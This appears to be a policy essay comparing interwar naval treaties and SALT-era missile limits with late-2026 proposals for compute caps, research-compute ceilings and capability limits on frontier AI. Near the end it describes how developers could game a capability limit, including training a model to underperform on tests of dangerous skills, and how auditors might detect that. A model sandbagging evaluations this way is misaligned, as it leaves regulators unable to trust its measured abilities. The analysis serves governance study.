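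In December 1926, Congress was considering a bill to build ten new cruisers, according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926* (1926). By February 1928, The Spectator (1928) reported an American program of 71 ships, none of which could be an additional battleship. Japan built cruisers and submarines up to the treaty limits. According to Hall, it also cheated by declaring two classes of cruiser at 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

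A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits, and relations between Britain and the US reached a low point. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 succeeded for three of the five powers. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the new ceilings in tons:

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
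| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The American allowance for heavy cruisers comes to exactly 10,000 tons per ship, which shows that the 1922 limit had become the standard size. The American total is almost the same as the 525,000 tons allowed for capital ships. Judged by the 1930 limits, the Washington treaty had therefore left about half of the American fleet uncapped, excluding carriers.

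### How the naval limits ended

France and Italy stayed outside the London treaty's new limits, and France came to have more submarines than Britain. The treaty's escalator clause allowed a country that felt threatened by an outsider's construction to exceed its own ceiling after notifying the others, who could then build more in proportion. Britain never used the clause because it feared upsetting the balance with the US and Japan.

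Japan did the most to bring the system down. Its nationalists resented the 5:3 ratio as an insult, and the London treaty set off a political crisis that helped remove the liberals from power. Japan's building programs of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired. Japan rejected new limits and then built battleships that Hall puts at 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum.

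The 1936 treaty between Britain, France and the US no longer capped the size of fleets. In Hall's view, it and the related agreements forbade only what their signatories would not or could not have done anyway.

### Did the naval cap only move the race?

American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* holds that a new race appeared after 1922 as admirals rushed to build cruisers just under the limit. In a February 1927 message to Congress, published in Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, President Coolidge wrote that competition stifled in one class of ship would sooner or later appear in others. He did not believe that such competition had begun yet, five years after the 1922 treaty.

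Hall is also more cautious about the cruiser race. He describes Britain and the US as on the brink of one in 1929 and credits the London treaty with preventing it. For several years afterwards, both countries kept fewer cruisers, destroyers and submarines than the treaty allowed.

Strong evidence suggests that the cap ended the most expensive part of the race. In 1920, the British navy wanted eight new capital ships at a cost of £84 million, as much as its entire budget for that year. Under the treaty, Britain built two. The treaty also reduced the threats that the rivals feared, at least at first. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that the head of Japan's delegation accepted limits on his own navy because they would make the American fleet less of a threat. In 1930, President Hoover went much further and announced the "final abolition" of naval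 competition between the greatest powers (*Statement About the London Naval Conference*), but his claim held true for only about six years.

The cap on capital ships held for fifteen years, and rivalry in cruisers followed. The records can't show how many battleships the three countries would have built without a treaty. Some of the restraint would probably have happened anyway, because money was short, the British Treasury was cutting the navy, and the powers had few serious quarrels in the 1920s.

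Cruisers were also a poor replacement for battleships. Hall notes that heavy cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, which had few of the gun duels they were designed for. Winning the cruiser race would therefore have gained a country much less than winning the battleship race.

### Missile launchers and warheads

SALT I produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. One limited missile defenses. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. A country could add submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that the US could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 if it gave up 54 old land-based ones. Since it started with 1,054 launchers on land, its total would stay at 1,710.

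The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile carried. The US was fitting its land-based and submarine missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which argue the American government's case for the agreement, projected that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without any new silos.

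*SALT Treaties* concludes that this growth seriously undercut the value of both SALT I and its successor, and attributes this to a delay in the talks. They should have opened in the fall of 1968 but began a year later. In the meantime, the US successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the negotiators then placed no restriction on MIRVs.

Later treaties moved in stages toward counting warheads. By November 1975, a joint draft of SALT II, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had an article on MIRVs, but the two sides had not agreed on how to verify it. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The finished treaty of 1979 limited the number of missiles with MIRVs. START, signed in 1991 and in effect from 1994 (Scher et al.), assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and capped the total. New START, signed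 in 2010, counted the warheads actually loaded on deployed missiles, and inspectors checked the counts on site.

### What the freeze achieved

The American briefing defends the freeze on the ground that it stopped the Soviet Union from adding launchers. The Soviets had been adding them quickly and had overtaken the US on land, while the US had added none since 1967 and had no plans to. The briefing argues that the Soviet lead would have kept growing without an agreement, but it also concedes that the Soviets may not have intended to build more.

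The companion agreement on missile defenses is better evidence that a cap can end an expensive contest. Russian Life (2007) describes an American plan for twelve defensive sites, and the agreement limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100. Limiting defenses also made each side less afraid that its own missiles would become useless.

The US had tested MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) before the talks began, so the freeze on launchers did not start the race in warheads, though it allowed that race to continue. Warhead counts also don't show what either government feared. After 1972, Soviet planners may have worried less about new American silos, but each existing silo had become more dangerous.

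### When a substitute restores the prize

The two cases suggest three conditions under which competitors can win with a substitute what the cap was meant to deny them.

1. The substitute replaces the capped input well.
2. Inspectors cannot count it.
3. Governments do not widen the cap before someone gains a decisive lead.

Cruisers met none of these conditions fully. They were weaker than battleships and easy to count, and the London treaty capped them eight years later, in 1930. MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, met the first two. With launchers frozen, doubling the warheads on each missile increased the number a country could deliver by as much as doubling the launchers would have.

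Algorithmic efficiency multiplies training compute in the same way, and it grows faster. If efficiency triples each year, the effective compute of a capped training run would grow in about seven months by the same factor as Minuteman warheads were expected to. Over eight years, the time between the Washington and London treaties, the effective compute of the largest legal run would grow about 6,600-fold. Efficiency may grow more slowly under a cap, but a treaty that took eight years to adjust would probably fail.

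| Input | Does it replace capped training compute? | Can inspectors count it? | Can the cap be widened in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other compute (experiments, long reasoning) | Well on some tasks | Yes, through chips | Probably, by limiting a company's total |
| Data | Partly | Volume yes, quality hardly | Partly, by counting the compute that generated it |
| Research talent | Only if researchers can make progress with small experiments | People yes, their ideas no | Only through limits on research |
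| Algorithms | Yes, by multiplying its effect | No | Only indirectly, by lowering the cap |

Compute outside the cap resembles cruisers, in that governments that had already located the chips could extend the cap to cover it if they agreed to. Algorithms resemble MIRVs, but inspectors can't check them as they could check the warheads on a missile. The closest equivalent to START's counting rule, which assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, would be to assume a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and lower the cap by that much. The US and the Soviet Union could set their numbers because they knew roughly what each type carried, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more.

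The naval cap also redirected research talent. Hall writes that naval architects, with no battleships to design, could work on only one kind of ship above 10,000 tons, the aircraft carrier, which became more important as aircraft improved. A cap on training runs could likewise lead AI researchers to work on approaches that need little compute.

### Where ships and missiles differ from AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) stresses that no outside authority can force a state to comply with an arms control treaty, so states usually rely on the threat that others will build the weapon too. It also finds that arms control is more likely to succeed when the line between what is permitted and what is forbidden is clear. A ceiling in FLOP draws such a line, which is partly why Scher and colleagues chose it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on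 more than fifty years of verifying nuclear agreements and suggests a compute threshold as one possible criterion for an AI treaty.

Hall attributes much of the naval treaties' success to the ships themselves. A warship was easy to measure and hard to hide, took years to build, and could not be converted to or from other uses. Data centers are also large and slow to build, but their operators can switch chips from serving customers to a forbidden training run without building anything.

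The naval cap also shrank the industry that supplied the ships. British orders fell so far that only one company still made heavy guns and armor plate, so no government could have rebuilt its battle fleet quickly. By contrast, a cap only on training runs would let the overhang grow. Davidson's proposal to stop building data centers is closer to the naval case.

Hall thinks a smaller industry and limits on ship size also slowed naval technology. A battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier. This partly supports the view that limits on hardware also hold back methods. But the important advances of the period were in aircraft, radar and anti-submarine warfare, which the limits on ships did not cover.

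Some cheating was also tolerable under the naval treaties, because naval strength depended on the whole fleet. Japan's oversized cruisers, for example, did not decide the balance in the Pacific. A developer needs to train only one model above the cap, and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore have to detect even isolated violations, which mattered less under a naval treaty.

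Battleships earned no revenue, so a cap on them left governments with more money to spend elsewhere, and finance ministers were among the naval treaties' strongest supporters. AI companies sell what they build, so a cap on training compute would save them the cost of a larger training run but also deprive them of the revenue they expected from it.

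## Limits on compute against limits on capability: the proposals of late 2026

Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the leaders of OpenAI proposed limits that do not depend on the size of a training run. The AI Futures Project would restrict what share of its chips a company may use to develop stronger models. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders would restrict how capable models may become before safety measures catch up. Advocates of compute caps object that a capability test preserves the incentive to race, because a company can pass the test and still win. The objection is true of some capability limits but not of others.

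### A ceiling on research compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Their letter prompted AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options:

1. Companies stop improving their models for a time and use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models stronger.
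3. Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

The project considers the fourth option the best in principle but the hardest to carry out well. It also admits that 1 percent a month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

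To stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, the second option would require them to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of research that its rivals could use. But companies would keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

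In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea of limiting research compute into a more detailed plan. Companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean give this example of a company before and after a cut:

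| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, including customer work later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a stricter ceiling of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

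Gan's assumption that chips double every six months gives a similar figure. A company that cut its research share from 66 to 15 percent would regain its old amount of research compute after about 13 months, so the cut could delay it by at most that long.

Larsen and Dean count experiments, generated data and the internal use of models for research as capabilities R&D. A cap on single training runs does not cover most of this work. However, a ceiling on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D does not limit how strong any one model can be. A company using 15 percent of the largest known data center, at 50 percent utilization, could complete a run of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than three times Aguirre's cap.

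The ceiling would also give companies a new reason to buy chips, since every hundred they added would let them use fifteen more for research. A company with five times as many chips as its rival would keep five times the research compute, whereas under a hard cap their largest training runs would be the same size.

### Ways around the ceiling

A company could evade the ceiling by having somebody else do the work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that uses the company's model to generate training data, sorts the data and sends it back. The company would appear only to have served a customer. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data. Even a complete pause would have gaps, because companies could stockpile generated data for later and engineers could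 keep making existing models cheaper to run.

In a longer version of the November plan, Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and about companies labeling capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, because many projects improve safety and capability at once. They would have each company publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to compute. They would also move the reports into companies' financial disclosures, where a false statement carries more legal risk, though staff could still deceive their own managers.

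Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent could be using 21 percent. That would weaken the ceiling without making it useless. The same error would make a low cap on training runs ineffective. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent of a year's chip-hours is enough for about 95 runs at MIRI's cap, but less than a tenth of one run at Aguirre's.

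The AI Futures Project also objects that any fixed share adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. That time would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help with safety research. The nine-month rule slows progress more at high levels of capability. The project expects a purely American slowdown to last only about a year, because it estimates that China would take that long to catch up if the US halted.

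### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's earlier proposals used compute only to choose which models to examine. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he suggested in June that models above a compute threshold undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed.

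By September, Amodei wanted to slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

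On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, which are summarized in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could stop both training and release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor. It also could not cross set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

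Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. These reasons also count against a hard cap near the present frontier, which would stop larger training runs no matter how good a company's safeguards were. A capability threshold fits better with his belief that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, because a developer that has done the safety work would be allowed to continue.

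The first reason applies only if China does not stop too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and advocates of a cap disagree mainly about enforcement. Otherwise, advocates have to show that AI cannot yet be built safely or that its benefits can wait.

The proposed wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. It would give people time to study a new model before that model helped build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has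 adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near a precipice, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, the waits would add up as follows:

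| Rule | Wait for each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own experiment | 14 days | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's age rule | 9 months | 4.5 years |

The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

A wait could also make a lead less valuable, though the leader would still arrive first. Suppose AI help shortened each generation to one month. A company a month ahead would then be a whole generation ahead. If a 90-day wait stretched each generation to four months, the same lead would be only a quarter of a generation. Davidson worries about the reverse, that a faster explosion makes small leads decisive.

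Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to at least January, to better protect it against theft and improve its alignment. Its researchers can still run smaller experiments, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A cap on large training runs would likewise let developers make up for part of the slowdown with smaller experiments.

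Outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so it probably did postpone something. Its rivals did not wait, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei himself calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

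### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

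The statement does not specify a level or an enforcer. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity and other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. If the actual next token had probability p, the model's error on it is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He sees training as building ever better predictors, from which new abilities emerge.

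OpenAI also published its own scores, measured on company code kept out of training. The scores and abilities in the table come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column converts each score to the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | New ability |
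|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Recent models | 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four difficulties Pachocki himself raises. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pre-training, above all in reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. And nobody knows what score a perfect predictor would reach.

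The unknown floor makes it hard to choose a limit. Suppose a company improves its score from 0.76 to 0.72. This removes 15 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 67 percent if the floor is 0.70. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring large leaps in intelligence. Two nearly identical limits could therefore allow very different models.

The progress that perplexity misses is a greater problem for a cap. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly three years of improvement through post-training and reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture, though he still finds it useful. OpenAI plans to fill the gap by combining perplexity with other tests, but a limit would then depend heavily on which tests regulators chose.

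PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from competitors. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that companies' scores are not directly comparable. For safeguards, Pachocki suggests a more advanced successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, but his plan does not specify how to measure success or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

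### The burden on smaller companies

Some critics suspect that leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, told his followers that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. He was responding in June to an earlier appeal for a slowdown, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026).

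Whether a compute threshold burdens small companies depends on its level. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the one in the EU AI Act, would apply to some of them. At 30 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour, a training run of that size costs about $19 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. That is 2 to 4 percent of the estimated cost of GPT-6 Astra. As chips become cheaper, more companies will exceed the threshold without coming closer to the frontier.

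The same threshold can also miss strong models. DeepSeek's R1 rivaled the best American models of its day with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare most startups, since a run that large would cost about $190 million, but it would miss more models like R1.

Some supporters of regulation share the concern. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz says that several model bills set their compute thresholds too low. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare young companies that do not work at the frontier, and his five principles cover only companies at or near it. A regulator would still have to identify those companies, and that is harder with test results that arrive after training than with the size of a planned run.

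A hard cap distributes the burden differently. On the same assumptions, a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP costs nearly $2 billion, so the cap would directly restrain only the richest companies. A run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so that cap would also restrain university laboratories and small startups.

### Which limits shrink the prize

A test that only triggers safeguards does not change how much a company gains by getting ahead, which is why audits do not slow the companies in Gan's model. If testers find that a model can break into secure networks, for example, the company restricts access, adds monitoring and starts training the next model.

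The power to block a release takes away more, because the company cannot sell the model. But the company can still use the model in its own research to build a better one. Amodei's June proposal, as The Context describes it, allowed this. His November principles would prevent much of it, since testers could stop training inside the company and the wait would keep new models out of capabilities research for a time.

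A threshold that a company may cross once its safeguards are good enough delays the reward for being first. If each company may cross as soon as it satisfies the assessors, the first to do so gets a head start, so companies would race to prove that their models are safe. This is better than a race in which they neglect safety, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate their evidence. If the threshold instead rises for everyone at once, nobody gets a head start, but each company has less reason to pay for safety research that would also let its rivals advance.

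An absolute limit on capability, if enforced, would remove the reward for building systems above it. It would do this more completely than a compute cap, because companies could not get past it with better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed such a limit in a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. OpenAI's first principle is similar, except that its limit would rise over time. Companies would therefore have reason to prepare for each increase, as they would under a compute cap that rose on a schedule.

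A limit reduces what companies can gain by racing if it stops even a company with excellent safeguards from going further, and if rivals believe it will last. Hard caps on compute meet the first condition by definition, while most of the capability limits under discussion do not. This difference has little to do with whether regulators count operations or test abilities.

### How the two limits compare in practice

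Regulators can check a compute cap before training begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. A limit on perplexity would partly solve this problem, because developers can forecast perplexity from smaller runs and measure it throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. But a perplexity forecast does not show which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which of OpenAI's scores. Even if a run stopped at the limit, somebody could steal the partly trained model or continue training it.

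Companies can game both limits. Under a compute cap, they would hide operations or mislabel them, but the chips, the electricity use and the records would remain as evidence. Under a capability limit, they would want their models to look weak. Developers ordinarily inflate their scores by training on material that resembles the test. To comply with a perplexity limit, they could instead leave such material out, so that the model predicted the test data badly but remained strong elsewhere. They could also train a model to underperform in tests of dangerous skills. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both checks would require deep access to the company.

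A fixed compute cap gets weaker every year as algorithms become more efficient. A capability limit does not, because a forbidden score stays forbidden even if a new method lets a developer reach it with a third of the compute. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave this as a personal reason for preferring limits on perplexity to limits on compute, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from better use of compute. But a limit based on perplexity alone covers only what perplexity measures, so better reasoning methods would still get around it.

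Rising efficiency also makes a capability limit harder to enforce. Suppose that reaching the limit takes 10^27 FLOP today and that this amount falls threefold each year. After five years it would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which a company could do in about two weeks with 7,000 H100s. Regulators would have many more companies to watch, and would need to find their chips first. A capability limit would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a compute cap.

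A hard cap does little to reward safety work and may even discourage it. Suppose a safer training method needs ten times as much compute to reach the same capability. Without a cap, a company can pay for the larger run. At the cap, if it used the safer method, it would have to release a model that performs like one trained the usual way with a tenth of the permitted compute. Under a capability limit, the company could use the safer method and still reach the highest permitted level.

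A conditional threshold goes further because companies get permission to continue by doing safety work. The AI Futures Project sees the same advantage in its risk ceiling, under which companies would gain from expensive monitoring or from withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and companies will press assessors to find their models safe. A government could also use such judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that was the same for everyone.
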